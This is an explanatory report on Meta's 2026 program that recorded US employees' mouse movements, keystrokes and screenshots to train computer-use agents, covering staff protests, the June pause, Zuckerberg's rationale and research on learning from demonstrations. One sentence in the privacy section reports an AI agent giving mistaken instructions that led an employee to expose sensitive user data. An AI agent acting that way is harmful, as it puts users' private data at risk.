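# Meta's June 2026 pause of its employee-data AI training program and Zuckerberg's "watching really smart people" rationale

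## What Meta recorded and why employees objected

On 22 June 2026, Meta paused a program that recorded how its US employees used their computers and turned the recordings into AI training data. The pause drew attention because, according to The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026), anyone at the company had been able to read a large collection of sensitive employee data. Employees had been protesting the program for two months, partly because they feared this kind of exposure.

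Meta calls the program the Model Capability Initiative (MCI), though WIRED's *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak* gives the name as "Model Compatibility Initiative". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, defended it at a staff meeting on 30 April by arguing that AI models learn from "watching really smart people do things", according to leaked audio quoted by Common Dreams (2026). Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, took employees' questions when the program began. Stephane Kasriel, a vice president in Meta Superintelligence Labs, the unit that builds the company's AI models, loosened the rules in a memo on 2 June.

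### What the tool captured

A staff AI research scientist announced MCI on Tuesday 21 April in an internal memo to a Superintelligence Labs channel. According to the memo, as reported in Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), the software logs mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, and occasionally takes snapshots of the screen.

The tool runs on a list of work-related apps and websites. Entrepreneur's *‘This Makes Me Super Uncomfortable’* mentions Gmail, Google Chat, the code editor VS Code and Metamate, Meta's in-house AI assistant. RTÉ adds LinkedIn, Wikipedia, GitHub and Slack. Meta put the tool on the work laptops of its US staff, both full-time employees and contingent workers, but not on their phones.

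The snapshots matter more than "from time to time" might suggest, because a record of where someone clicked is nearly useless to a model that can't tell whether they clicked a Send button or a blank margin. The snapshots also capture whatever else is on the screen. Much of the dispute that followed was about this other content, which employees kept worrying about while Meta kept describing the tool in terms of clicks and menus.

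### What Meta wanted it for

Meta wanted the recordings to train computer-use agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by operating software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. According to the 21 April memo, the company's models still struggled with ordinary actions such as choosing from a dropdown menu or using keyboard shortcuts, and employees could help "simply by doing their daily work". Meta spokesman Andy Stone gave Reuters the same reason, saying that agents meant to complete everyday tasks need real examples of people doing so.

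Meta needed data on tasks as simple as using dropdown menus because people publish what they write but rarely publish a record of themselves working. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes a 2024 interview with Alexandr Wang, who now runs Superintelligence Labs and was then chief executive of the data-labeling firm Scale AI. Wang called the lack of data the biggest blocker for many of the abilities he wanted to build, and said that no pool of valuable agent data was "just sitting around anywhere". Meta was not the only company looking for such data. Roytburg (2026), in *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*, noted that OpenAI had reportedly asked contractors to upload real presentations and spreadsheets from their previous jobs.

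On 20 April, the day before the MCI announcement, Bosworth sent staff a memo describing a company in which agents "primarily do the work" and employees direct and review them. He wrote that the agents would detect where employees had felt the need to step in and do better the next time. Bosworth did not explain how Meta would train these agents, but Stone confirmed to Reuters that MCI data would be among the inputs.

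Within two days, employees could read both that the recordings would teach models to use menus and that Meta was building agents to take over most of their work. The two statements are compatible, since agents would need to use dropdown menus to do those jobs. But the first made the program sound much more limited than the plan it was part of.

Stone told Reuters that Meta would use MCI data only to train models, not to assess anyone's performance, and that it had safeguards for "sensitive content". He did not say which kinds of data the safeguards would exclude.

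### No way to refuse

The top-rated comment under the announcement came from an employee who was "super uncomfortable" and asked how to opt out. At launch, MCI recorded US staff whether or not they consented. Bosworth replied that there was no option to opt out on a work laptop. Entrepreneur reported that colleagues responded with crying, shocked and angry emoji. Another employee told him that his "callousness" was concerning.

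A pop-up on each laptop prompted the user to enable the tool. Some employees ignored the pop-ups and others disabled the software, according to Shopifreaks' *Meta scales back its employee tracking tool after staff backlash* (2026), which cites reporting by The Information. But the chief technology officer had already ruled out refusal, so employees could hardly count on either method to avoid taking part. Employees later circulated a petition claiming, without details, that executives had a "selective opt-out" of their own.

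Employees had little legal basis for objecting in the United States. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Yale, told Reuters that there is no federal limit on worker surveillance and that state laws require at most that employers inform workers in broad terms. Valerio De Stefano, a law professor at York University in Toronto, thought European law would probably prohibit this kind of monitoring. German courts allow keystroke logging only in exceptional circumstances, such as suspicion of a serious crime. Meta installed MCI only in the United States, and Platformer noted that the one way for an employee to opt out was to move to Europe.

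### Private material on work screens

Employees asked Bosworth how Meta would avoid collecting their health or financial information, since the tool could monitor their activity in Gmail. He replied that anyone with concerns might do best not to check personal email on a work computer. When they asked what sort of privacy review the program had gone through, he answered that it had completed one, "the usual kind?"

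The petitioners gave a different account in their letter, which became public through reasonableklout's Hacker News forum post, *Petition against Meta's employee training data collection for ML models*. They wrote that employees had asked which reviews Meta had conducted, including the "people data reviews" it requires for employee data, and that nobody had provided a completed one. Both accounts can be true, because a review can exist without the staff seeing it, but employees who haven't seen one have only Bosworth's word to rely on.

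Workers feared that the tool could expose passwords, unreleased product details, immigration status, health records and family details, according to Cryptonewz's *Meta Employees Protest Mouse-Tracking Tool Built to Train AI Models*, a secondhand account. A snapshot of a login page shows a password only as dots, but a keystroke log holds the actual characters unless the software skips password fields. Stone had not explained whether MCI skipped them.

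Bosworth's advice about personal email covers only part of this problem. Employees can keep their own medical letters off a work laptop, but not other people's if handling them is their job. Meta later conceded this by allowing some of these employees to apply for an exemption.

The petitioners went further and called it "inevitable" that the program would collect and store Social Security numbers and protected health information. They cited two earlier incidents at Meta. In 2024 the Irish Data Protection Commission fined the company €91 million for storing user passwords in plain text. In March 2026 a Meta employee followed mistaken instructions from an AI agent and exposed sensitive user data to colleagues. Meta's assurances in April were mostly about how it would use the data. It said the data would train models and that managers would not see it at review time. Promises about use don't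 protect people from accidental leaks, and on this point the petitioners seem to have had the stronger argument well before June.

### Layoffs and the fear of training a replacement

In the same week as the April memos, Meta confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce, and leave another 6,000 positions unfilled. The notices began going out on 20 May, at 4 a.m. in Singapore. Two days earlier, another 7,000 employees had learned that Meta was moving them to new AI projects. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Meta begins laying off 8,000 employees amid A.I. transformation* (2026), which carries the New York Times report, presents the cuts alongside the company's planned spending of $125 billion to $145 billion for the year, more than double the 2025 figure, with much of it going to AI.

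Many employees saw the tracking software as "tantamount to helping design their own bot replacements", according to Allwork.Space's *Meta Employees Protest Mouse-Tracking Software Amid Growing Unrest* (2026), a Reuters story. They could point to the reorganization as evidence. Four employees told the Times that a new team of around 2,000 people, Applied AI and Engineering, would build AI tools from the data MCI collected. People who joined the team were safe from the May layoffs. Managers had instructions to explain that joining was mandatory, and some workers began calling the process a "Draft".

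Bosworth's memo gives the fear some support, and a later Reuters investigation, which the newsletter writer Gergely quotes at length in *The Pulse*, gives more. In January 2026 Zuckerberg and his senior staff had drawn up a plan called Project OT (for "Organization Transformation"), under which AI would take over much of the daily work and many teams would shrink by as much as 60%. The plan called for rounds of cuts in May and November. Zuckerberg dropped the November round on the night of 19 May, hours before the first layoffs.

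Gergely concludes that the employees were right, which seems fair as a judgment of what the leadership intended. The part the recordings played is less clear. The plan was made about three months before MCI's launch, so it cannot have been based on MCI data, and nothing in the quoted reporting shows that a model trained on those data was ready to do anyone's job. Employees had good reason to think that Meta hoped to need fewer of them. They were guessing that their own mouse movements would bring this about, but the guess was plausible after Bosworth's memo.

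### Wider collection than Meta first described

On 29 May, Reuters reported on internal documents showing that MCI collected more data than the April announcement had implied (Paul and Sterling, 2026). Meta confirmed parts of the report. The tool drew on more than 200 apps and websites. Meta also acknowledged in a question-and-answer document for staff that the tool would capture emails and direct messages that people in other countries sent to US colleagues. Messages from an employee in Dublin or London could therefore end up in the training data even though her laptop had no tracker.

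According to the same document, Meta would "dissociate" the data from information that identified the employee, and so could not look up or delete any one person's records. This offers some privacy, but European law requires companies to be able to look up and delete a person's records, and the petitioners claimed a similar right to deletion under California law. Dissociation may also do little for snapshots, because removing an employee's name from a file label does not remove it from a picture of her inbox.

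Dave Arnold, another Meta spokesman, told Reuters that MCI focused on how people interact with computers, not on the content of their screens. Meta similarly told the Irish Data Protection Commission, its lead privacy regulator in the EU, that neither EU employee data nor the recording of screen content was part of the tool's "primary purpose". Both answers described Meta's aims, but in neither did Meta deny that the tool records content, which the April memo had openly described. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy group NOYB, thought that even indirectly capturing employees' messages could break EU rules, because people had written them to do their jobs and Meta was now using them for something else.

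The more serious claims came from an employee who had examined MCI's log files with the help of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and posted her findings internally. She said Meta had attached MCI to its existing data security software, which gave the tool access to code changes, the web addresses people visited, whatever they copied and pasted, and the times their computers slept and woke. She also said MCI stored this data unencrypted, and so less securely than the security software did. She argued that this much data would support "a complete behavioral model of how a knowledge worker does their job," including which menu option to pick, where to paste the result and what to do next.

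Reuters attributed these findings to her. Arnold called her conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but would not address the specific claims. Her post later disappeared, and he would not say whether Meta had removed it. Log files are fairly direct evidence, and colleagues who repeated the analysis got the same result. But an AI model helped read the logs, and the colleagues may have repeated any mistakes in the original analysis. The claim of unencrypted storage seems credible but contested, and Meta could probably have settled it by saying whether the data was encrypted. The June failure was a separate issue about who inside Meta could open the data.

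Employees working from home complained that MCI increased their internet usage, in some cases using up a month's quota within days, according to Reuters. This lends some independent support to the idea that MCI gathered a great deal of data. Mouse and keyboard logs alone cannot use that much. If a person produces 50,000 keystrokes and a million pointer positions in a day, and each takes 40 bytes to store, the total is about 42 megabytes, less than many people use in a few minutes of video. Either the snapshots were large or frequent, or the tool was uploading a lot of other data, or it had a bug. Arnold declined to answer detailed questions about how much data it was ingesting.

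### The petition and the June concessions

On 12 May employees put up flyers in at least five US offices, including on vending machines and toilet paper dispensers. The flyers read "Don't want to work at the Employee Data Extraction Factory?" and directed people to the petition. Both the flyers and the petition cited the National Labor Relations Act, the US law that protects workers who organize for better conditions. In Britain, where MCI was not running, a group of Meta employees began a union drive with United Tech and Allied Workers.

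The petitioners wanted Meta to commit to collecting no computer-use data from employees, contingent workers or interns for AI training. They objected to the collection itself because these workers had not consented to it. Better filters or a promise not to misuse the data would not have met their demand.

There were more than 1,000 signatures on 20 May, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, and more than 1,500 in the first days of June, according to The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked*. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) reported more than 1,600 by 17 June. More than 2,000 people liked a post by the software engineer Mack Ward that urged colleagues to sign, and nearly 20,000 saw another engineer's post against the program, which Futurism quotes from WIRED.

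The 1,600 signatories were only about 2% of a workforce that stood at 78,000 before the layoffs, but that share probably understates the opposition. The 78,000 includes people abroad whose laptops Meta did not track. Many signatories also gave their names and job titles while the company was choosing whom to dismiss, so plenty of people who disliked the program must have decided not to sign.

Meta made some concessions on 2 June. *Exclusive-Meta scales back plan for internal mouse-tracking tech, citing staff concerns* (Paul, 2026) describes the memo in which Kasriel told staff that they could now pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and request an exemption from the program. His team had also made "several optimizations" to reduce the drain on laptop batteries. Kasriel did not concede any fault in the privacy protections, which he said had gone through several layers of risk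 review before launch. But he acknowledged that employees were worried about personal data on work devices and wanted more control over when the tool ran.

Fairly few employees were eligible for a full exemption. *Meta is scaling back its employee keystroke-tracking program after worker backlash* (Tolomia, 2026), citing Engadget's reporting, lists remote workers with limited bandwidth, employees who regularly handle sensitive information, and those who have trouble keeping a laptop charged. Meta thus addressed the complaint about home internet use at least partly by letting the worst-affected people apply to leave the program.

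Everyone else could now pause MCI for half an hour. Recording remained the default, and avoiding it for an eight-hour day would have taken sixteen pauses, if the software allowed that many. This was much less than the petitioners had asked for. They kept the petition open after Kasriel's memo, and employees continued to sign it.

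## What Zuckerberg said about watching "really smart people"

Zuckerberg defended MCI and gave his reasons for it at an all-hands meeting on Thursday 30 April 2026, nine days after staff learned of the program and 53 days before the pause. Nothing he said there explains why Meta later stopped it. Some coverage conflated the two events. The headline of IBTimes UK's *'Watching Really Smart People'* (2026), published two days after the pause, follows the April quotation with "Zuckerberg Pauses Meta Spyware", so readers could easily think he said it in June. Meta's explanation in June was about data protection, as eWeek's *Meta Halts Employee-Tracking Program After Employee Data Exposed* reported.

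### How the remarks became public

Angry employees had been criticizing Zuckerberg and other executives on the company's internal message forum, and he had not yet spoken to them directly about the layoffs, which Reuters had first reported in March. Reuters listened to the session, and its reporter Paul wrote about Zuckerberg's comments on job cuts that day.

His remarks about MCI leaked almost at once. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported them, and the Korean agency Yonhap had picked up the story by 1 May. Asia Business Daily's *Because Our Employees Are Highly Intelligent* carries Yonhap's version, which gives the gist of what he said about smart people and contractors. The quotations were translated from English into Korean and back, so the wording is not his. The article also reverses one of Meta's promises. In it, Meta says it will use the data only for "performance evaluation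 and model training", whereas Stone had told Reuters that Meta would not use the data to assess performance.

The remarks drew far more attention on 19 May, when the labor-focused media organization More Perfect Union posted the audio. It wrote in the caption that Zuckerberg "tells employees that he's training AI on them ahead of mass layoffs". Meta began sending layoff notices the next day, as the clip went viral.

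Neither NDTV nor The Week's *Leaked Meta clip sparks outrage* (2026) could establish whether the recording was real or a deepfake, and NDTV added that Meta had neither reacted to the clip nor confirmed it. A fake seems unlikely, because The Information had reported the central claims 18 days before the audio appeared. But a forger could have worked from that article, so it mainly supports the claims it contained. The version of the article that Asia Business Daily carried does not include Zuckerberg's assurances about privacy or his comment on secrecy, so the recording is the main evidence for those.

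Some of the quotations in circulation are unreliable. *We're Studying You to Figure Out How to Make This All More* (South, 2026) presents its headline as Zuckerberg's leaked comment, but the sentence is missing from the passages that other outlets transcribed. Common Dreams quotes the recording at length but stops one sentence early, so Zuckerberg seems to be comparing his staff with people in general. The fuller quotation in The Register's article, which Blizine (2026) reposted, shows that he was comparing them with contractors.

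### The argument in steps

Put in order, the argument runs as follows:

1. AI development is in a phase where models "learn from watching really smart people do things".
2. Much of the industry gets its training data through contract companies, which supply outside workers to do tasks. The average intelligence of Meta's employees is "significantly higher" than that of the people available this way.
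3. Meta has "thousands and thousands of extremely strong engineers", and others in the industry do not.
4. Meta can therefore improve its models faster than its rivals by having them learn from its own staff. In coding, Zuckerberg expected this to "dramatically increase" what the model could do.

Zuckerberg called the comparison with contractors a "basic insight and hypothesis" and prefaced the prediction about coding with "we think". Most headlines about the clip left out these qualifications. He was describing a bet that Meta was making, and in the published passages he cited no experiment or measurement showing that it was working.

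In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, Wang's old company, which Platformer says built its business on harvesting workflow data from contractors. Yet less than a year later, Zuckerberg told employees that they were a better source of data than the people such companies hire. He did not say that Meta would stop buying contractor data, and it could well use both.

Meta did not apply Zuckerberg's distinction in MCI, which also recorded contingent workers and staff who were not engineers. If most of the value lay in watching its strongest engineers, the company could have asked a few thousand of them to volunteer and recorded no one else.

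Zuckerberg also shifted from intelligence to skill, beginning with how smart the average employee is and ending with how good Meta's engineers are at engineering. Intelligence and skill probably go together in coding, but they may not in other office work. A brilliant programmer who files an expense report twice a year is likely to do it worse than an administrator who files ten a day.

His claim about rivals holds for start-ups, but it's hard to see how it holds for Google or Microsoft, which also employ very large numbers of engineers. Meta might still get ahead of them by being more willing to record its own employees and tolerate a staff revolt, but other companies could do the same.

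The coding example also falls short as a defense of MCI because it describes work done specifically to train the model. Zuckerberg spoke of having people inside the company "build tools or solve tasks that help teach the model how to code", whereas MCI records whatever employees are already doing. Meta already had people for this work. According to Reuters, it had created its Applied AI engineering team in March to improve the models' coding, and in April it began moving "strong" software engineers there. The two efforts overlapped, since the team was also due to use MCI data. But the boldest prediction in the speech was about assigned work, so it could come true even if recording everybody's laptop added very little.

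Cost is one reason to record employees' ordinary work as well as assign them tasks designed for a model. The News International's *Zuckerberg leaked audio shows Meta used employees to train AI* puts the median Meta employee's compensation at $388,200, down from $417,400 a year earlier. Assuming a 2,000-hour working year, Meta pays roughly $194 for each hour such an employee spends on designed tasks, while recording ordinary work adds nothing to the wage bill. Zuckerberg did not mention this in the published passages, but it must have been part of the attraction.

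### Dropdown menus and expert work

In the 21 April memo, the Meta researcher who announced MCI had given a more modest reason for it. The models were bad at things like dropdown menus, and "all Meta employees" could help. Zuckerberg's argument only works if the employee is doing something that most people can't, but a student, a retired accountant or one of the contractors he thought inferior could demonstrate a dropdown menu just as well.

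Harvey (2026), in *Leaked Audio Reveals Why Meta Tracked Employees Before Layoffs*, writes that Meta described the program publicly as teaching models to use software and privately as learning from its best people, and calls this gap "the whole story." The two explanations do differ, but they don't divide so neatly into public and private. Both of the April memos were internal, and Reuters published the contents of both. Bosworth had already set out the larger ambition in his, promising to be "rigorous" about building up data and evals (tests of how well a model performs) for every type of interaction employees have at work. Zuckerberg added the reason for preferring Meta's employees to anyone else.

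One recording can serve both aims. Suppose an engineer is tracking down a crash. She opens the error log, searches for a function's name, reads two files, changes a line in one of them and runs the tests again. Any computer user could make those clicks, but knowing which file to open and which line to change takes expertise. Zuckerberg said the model would learn "how smart people use computers to accomplish tasks", which is broad enough to cover both the clicks and the expertise.

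The aims require Meta to collect very different data, however. To teach a model about menus, Meta needs a picture of the menu and the position of the click. It could blur the text of every message on the screen and stop collecting once it had enough examples. To teach a model how the engineer found the bug, it needs the log, the code and perhaps the chat in which a colleague suggested where to look. Without them, the data would show that she clicked on line 40 but not why.

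This makes it harder to accept Arnold's later statement to Reuters that MCI did not focus on the content of people's screens. His description fits the aim in the April memo but not Zuckerberg's. Zuckerberg had told employees that Meta was feeding "a very large amount of content" into the model. He may have used "content" loosely, but his argument holds only if the content mattered.

### Assurances and secrecy

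Zuckerberg also tried to reassure the employees Meta was recording. He said that "no human" was watching them work and that Meta was using the data only to train the model, not for "surveillance or performance tracking or anything like that".

These promises, like Meta's in April, covered how it used the data but not who could open the files or how long it would keep them. Taken literally, "no human" is also a hard promise to keep, because people who prepare training data normally look at samples, if only to check that the recordings are usable.

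The News International reports a stronger assurance, that the collected content contained no identifying information. This is the outlet's paraphrase, and it goes further than the Zuckerberg statements it quotes. It also can't be right, because the tool takes pictures of people's inboxes.

The Week reported speculation that Meta was using the software to sort employees by their usefulness to its AI, with the layoffs in mind. Zuckerberg's denial of performance tracking, if true, rules this out, and The Week offered no evidence for it. The timing doesn't support it either, since Meta had announced MCI only 29 days before the first layoff notices went out.

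Zuckerberg expected the meeting to leak, and he told employees that it was not "strategically" in their interest for Meta to explain the program in "all the detail that we normally would". Harvey and The News International both print "your interest", but "our interest" would make better sense because the strategy is the company's, and the two words are easy to confuse in a recording. Either way, he seems to have worried that competitors would hear whatever employees heard. The Information's report soon showed that the meeting had leaked.

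His caution suggests that he cared more about having the models learn from smart people than about teaching them basic computer use. Competitors would gain very little from hearing that Meta was teaching its models to use dropdown menus, and Stone had already told reporters about that. Secrecy is worthwhile only if the method gives Meta an edge, and according to Zuckerberg, the edge came from the quality of the people being recorded.

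Zuckerberg was asking employees to trust his assurances while telling them that he was deliberately leaving out details. Competition might justify silence about how Meta would use the recordings to build a better model. But employees had also been asking which privacy reviews the program had passed and which kinds of data the filters removed, and Meta could have answered both questions without giving much away to Google.

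### Training their replacements

Many employees and outside critics heard the argument as an admission that staff were training the systems that would replace them. Zuckerberg had rejected that link at the same meeting. According to Paul, he said that Meta had "two major cost centers", computing infrastructure and people, and that spending more on computing left less for people. He called the cuts unrelated to the company's work on agents. He also said that getting employees to use AI tools was "not the thing that's driving layoffs", but added that "we'll see how all this stuff trends". Asia Business Daily reports that after Meta's earnings announcement the day before, he had said AI would help people do the work they wanted to do, not replace them.

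More Perfect Union's caption linked the training to the layoffs again, and much of the coverage followed it. Harvey joked that Meta had invented a way to "learn by watching employees do it, then replace them", but conceded that learning from elite engineers was a solid training strategy. Chen Avnery, an AI governance adviser quoted by Common Dreams, thought that every company was doing the same and that Meta "just said it out loud", but gave no evidence about the other companies.

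Platformer had made a more developed version of the criticism in April, before Zuckerberg spoke. It compared MCI to Taylorism, in which managers timed factory workers with a stopwatch and broke skilled jobs into standard motions that lower-paid workers could perform. The comparison fits Zuckerberg's argument much better than it fits a project to learn how people use menus, where it is a little strained, because he wanted to record employees for a skill that was hard to find elsewhere.

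NDTV reported a concern that employees might be "unknowingly" helping to automate their own jobs. The word doesn't fit Meta's US staff, who had read the memo or at least seen the pop-up but had no way to say no. It is more accurate for their colleagues abroad, whose messages the tool could pick up from American screens before Meta acknowledged that it did so.

Stone said Meta's purpose was to build agents that "help people complete everyday tasks". Platformer connects this to the company's mission of "personal superintelligence". On that reading, Meta's employees were simply a convenient group to learn from, and customers would be the eventual users. But Meta had also assigned its Applied AI team to build agents that could do most of the work of making, testing and shipping its own products. A model that had learned to code from Meta's best engineers would be useful for both purposes, so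 the critics' case did not depend on Stone lying.

Zuckerberg's account of the layoffs has held up less well. He told the meeting that he had no "crystal ball plan" for the next three years, but he did have Project OT, a plan for the rest of 2026 that combined layoffs with handing work to AI. The cost of computing may still have been one reason for the May layoffs, given how steeply Meta's spending was rising. But it is hard to believe that the layoffs were unrelated to the reorganization around agents when the same plan contained both. *Mark Zuckerberg Had a Secret Plan to Replace Meta Staff With AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the plan later failed when Meta tried to carry it out. The leadership evidently wanted to replace much of its employees' work before it was able to.

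Zuckerberg's argument gives Meta one reason to keep excellent engineers if models learn best from them, and those who joined the Applied AI team were safe from the May layoffs. But this reason lasts only as long as the models can still learn from these engineers, and it never applied to employees whose work Meta did not think worth copying.

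## Whether models learn more from watching skilled people

In experiments, models tend to learn more from recordings of experienced people than from recordings of inexperienced ones, but the difference can be small. Zuckerberg's claim was about intelligence, which these experiments did not measure. In several recent tests, the best demonstrator for a computer-use agent was another AI model.

### How recorded work becomes training data

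Engineers can't simply show a model a day of someone's work. They cut the recording into small examples, each pairing a screen with what the person did next, and attach a description of what the person was trying to achieve. Suppose an employee wants to file Tuesday's $42 taxi fare as a travel expense. Her recording might come down to this:

| Screen before the action | Recorded action |
| --- | --- |
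| Home page of the expense site | Click "New expense" |
| Empty form | Click the category menu |
| Open menu listing meals, travel and lodging | Click "Travel" |
| Form with the category filled in | Click the amount box |
| Form with the cursor in the amount box | Type "42.00" |
| Completed form | Click "Submit" |
| Confirmation page | Stop |

Each action changes the screen, so every row after the first shows the result of the action above it. The model gets the goal and the screen and has to predict the action.

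A raw recording is much messier than this. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OpenCUA*, describe in detail how they turned recordings of paid annotators into AgentNet, a public dataset of 22,625 computer tasks:

1. Their software captured video of the screen along with every mouse and keyboard signal. One task could produce thousands of these signals.
2. A set of rules merged the signals into meaningful actions. Separate key presses became a typed word, and a wandering mouse path became a single click.
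3. The software paired each action with the screen just before it. For clicks it went back to before the mouse started moving, because a pointer already resting on the right button would give the answer away.
4. The annotators wrote down the goal of each task, and an AI model later sharpened the vague ones.
5. People checked and graded every task. An AI model then compared the screens before and after each action to find wrong or redundant steps, which the trained model did not learn to copy.
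6. The same AI model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote out the reasoning that might have led to each remaining action.

The team then trained its models to reproduce the reasoning and the actions. In its basic form, this kind of training is behavior cloning, which adjusts a model until it gives the recorded actions the highest possible probability:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\log \pi_\theta\!\left(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t},\,g_i\right)$$

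Here *N* is the number of recordings and *T<sub>i</sub>* is the number of actions in recording *i*. For that recording, *g<sub>i</sub>* is the goal, *s<sub>i,t</sub>* is the screen before action *t*, and *a<sub>i,t</sub>* is the action the person took. The model's adjustable numbers are *θ*, and *π<sub>θ</sub>* is the probability the model assigns to an action given the screen and the goal. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, gives an equivalent version with a minus sign, so training minimizes the total.

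If the model gives "click Travel" a probability of 0.5, that row adds −0.69 to the sum. At 0.9 it adds −0.11, so training pushes the probability up. The formula doesn't depend on who the person was or whether anyone approved the expense. An employee who chose "Meals" by mistake would push the model toward "Meals" just as strongly, unless someone had filtered out that step.

The best theoretical support for Zuckerberg's argument is a limit of imitation learning. According to the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), an imitating agent is not generally meant to outperform the expert it copies. If this were the only consideration, a company would want the best demonstrators it could find.

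### Small errors over a long task

A model can be good at predicting the next action and still fail at most long tasks. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing 50 steps is 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 61%. At 99.5% per step, the chance rises to about 78%. At 99% per step, its chance of completing 500 steps is less than 1%.

These figures assume, not quite correctly, that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one. An agent that picks the wrong category can often notice and change it, which makes the real odds better. But a mistake can also take it to a screen that no demonstrator reached, where it is more likely to make another. *Physical AI* makes the same point about robots, whose success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the situations they encounter.

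*MolmoWeb* (Gupta, Wolters and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent trained to use websites. The agent completed 78.2% of the tasks in the WebVoyager test with one attempt at each, and 94.7% when it had four attempts and an AI judge picked the best. Many of the failures must therefore have been slips on tasks the agent could do. But the team also saw it get stuck, scrolling or clicking in the same place repeatedly.

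Someone who files every expense correctly never shows a model what to do after choosing the wrong category. Wang and colleagues dropped the usual requirement that annotators make no mistakes, because a dataset of only correct actions limits a model's ability to detect errors and recover from them. Ordinary office work is full of mistakes and corrections, which is a reason to record it, but a weaker reason to record only the most capable people.

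### What a work log leaves out

The AgentNet annotators knew they were demonstrating a task and said what it was. MCI recorded people doing their jobs, so its logs would not normally include a goal. The employee with the taxi fare might open the expense site, answer a message from her manager, check her calendar for the date of the trip and then return to the form. Before training on this log, Meta would have to work out where the task began and ended and which clicks belonged to it.

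An AI model can do some of this in hindsight. Gupta and colleagues had software click through websites along planned routes, then asked a language model to write, for each route, an instruction that those clicks would have satisfied. The same method should work on an expense form, where the confirmation page shows the purpose. It would be much less reliable for an hour in which an engineer reads code and changes nothing.

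Recordings of screens and actions also leave out the person's reasoning, which seems to matter a great deal. When Wang and colleagues trained a model on about 27,000 recordings without any reasoning, it completed 4.4% of tasks on OSWorld, a test of 369 tasks on a real desktop. Their best model, trained with written reasoning, reached 45.0% on a corrected version of the test. That model was also much larger and had more data, including 8,000 demonstrations by an AI agent, so the improvement wasn't all due to the written reasoning. In a narrower comparison, replacing short reasoning with a fuller version that reflected on earlier mistakes raised a smaller model's score from 11.5% to 15.3%.

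Claude had to guess the reasoning from what was on the screen, which is easy enough for a taxi fare. But an engineer may open a particular file because they remember a similar crash from two years ago or something a colleague said at lunch, and neither would be in the recording. This is a problem for Zuckerberg's argument, because a screen recorder captures less of a person's work when more of that work depends on thinking.

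A log also doesn't record whether the work was any good. An expense claim, for example, may be rejected a week after the recording ends. Code would be easier for Meta to judge, because it can check whether the tests passed and whether colleagues accepted the change. *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (2026) reports experiments in which AI models turned agents' past attempts into written instructions for other agents. Instructions drawn only from failed attempts consistently did worst, although failures were sometimes informative when mixed with successes.

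The snapshots may be a further weakness. In *CUA-Suite*, Nayak, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue that sparse screenshots miss the visual feedback people respond to between actions. They recorded experts continuously at 30 frames per second, covering about 55 hours and 10,000 tasks in 87 professional applications. According to Meta's April memo, MCI took only occasional snapshots, though the complaints about home internet use suggest it may have taken them more often.

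Some evidence suggests that a large enough collection can make up for missing goals and reasoning. Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* describes FDM-1, a model trained on part of an 11-million-hour collection of screen videos. Most of the videos had no record of keystrokes and clicks, so the company trained a separate model on 40,000 hours of contractor recordings to infer them from the video. For example, if a "K" appears in a document, someone probably pressed K. FDM-1 then learned to predict the next action from the preceding video, without written reasoning.

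In the company's own tests, models trained on the inferred actions did better than those trained on contractor recordings at hitting targets with the mouse and operating menus and buttons. They improved more slowly at typing and at tasks involving words, which the company attributes to errors in the inferred labels. MCI would not have this problem, because it logged the real keystrokes. FDM-1's results are therefore encouraging for recording a whole workforce. But its data mixed film editing, coding livestreams and video game play, and the company describes no attempt to select smart people.

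### People compared with AI demonstrators

Gupta and colleagues also ran a direct comparison between human and AI demonstrators. They collected 2,700 recordings from crowdworkers and 2,700 from an AI agent, using the same task instructions for both, and trained the same model on each set. The model that learned from the AI agent did better on all three tests:

| Source of the 2,700 demonstrations | WebVoyager | DeepShop | Online-Mind2Web |
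| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 35.4% | 19.8% | 9.0% |
| AI agent | 53.0% | 24.4% | 16.8% |

They suggest two reasons. People explore when they don't know a website, so their recordings contain detours that a model then copies. The AI agent also worked from a text description of the page's structure, which let it go straight to the right button. The first reason would apply less to Meta, since an employee who files expenses every month knows where the button is. If so, Meta's staff might well give better demonstrations than crowdworkers, but because they know the software rather than because they are smarter.

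Jung, Lu and colleagues (2026), most of them at the chipmaker NVIDIA, found a larger gap in *ProCUA-SFT Technical Report*. They started with UI-TARS 7B, a model that completed 26.3% of OSWorld tasks. After further training on the human recordings in AgentNet, its score fell to between 8% and 10%. When they instead used 93,000 demonstrations by an AI model, it rose to 45.0%. They blame the fall on annotators' mistakes and on the narrowness of the human tasks, most of which used a single application.

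The gap is smaller when the two models are compared after similar amounts of training. The 45.0% came after about 4,800 training steps, while the model trained on human data had only 750. At around 700 steps, the model trained on AI demonstrations scored 27.3%, or 30.9% when the team balanced the demonstrations across combinations of applications. That is still far ahead of the model trained on human data, but the lead is about 20 points instead of 35. The model trained on AI demonstrations also scored only 11.7% early on, so some of the initial drop may have come from retraining itself.

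Wang and colleagues got much better results from their own recordings. A small model's score on OSWorld rose from 9.8% to 18.5% when they expanded its training set from 7,000 to 27,000 recordings, with most of the added ones coming from Windows and Mac computers. Human recordings can clearly help, but how much depends heavily on what else goes into the training.

Jung and colleagues also relied on people's work. They modeled their tasks on instructions from AgentNet and filled the simulated desktops with 912 real spreadsheets and about 10,000 real presentations. The demonstrations came from Kimi-K2.5, a model made by Moonshot AI, which had helped build AgentNet. Kimi-K2.5 may therefore have learned from human recordings before it outperformed them.

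### Skilled and unskilled demonstrators

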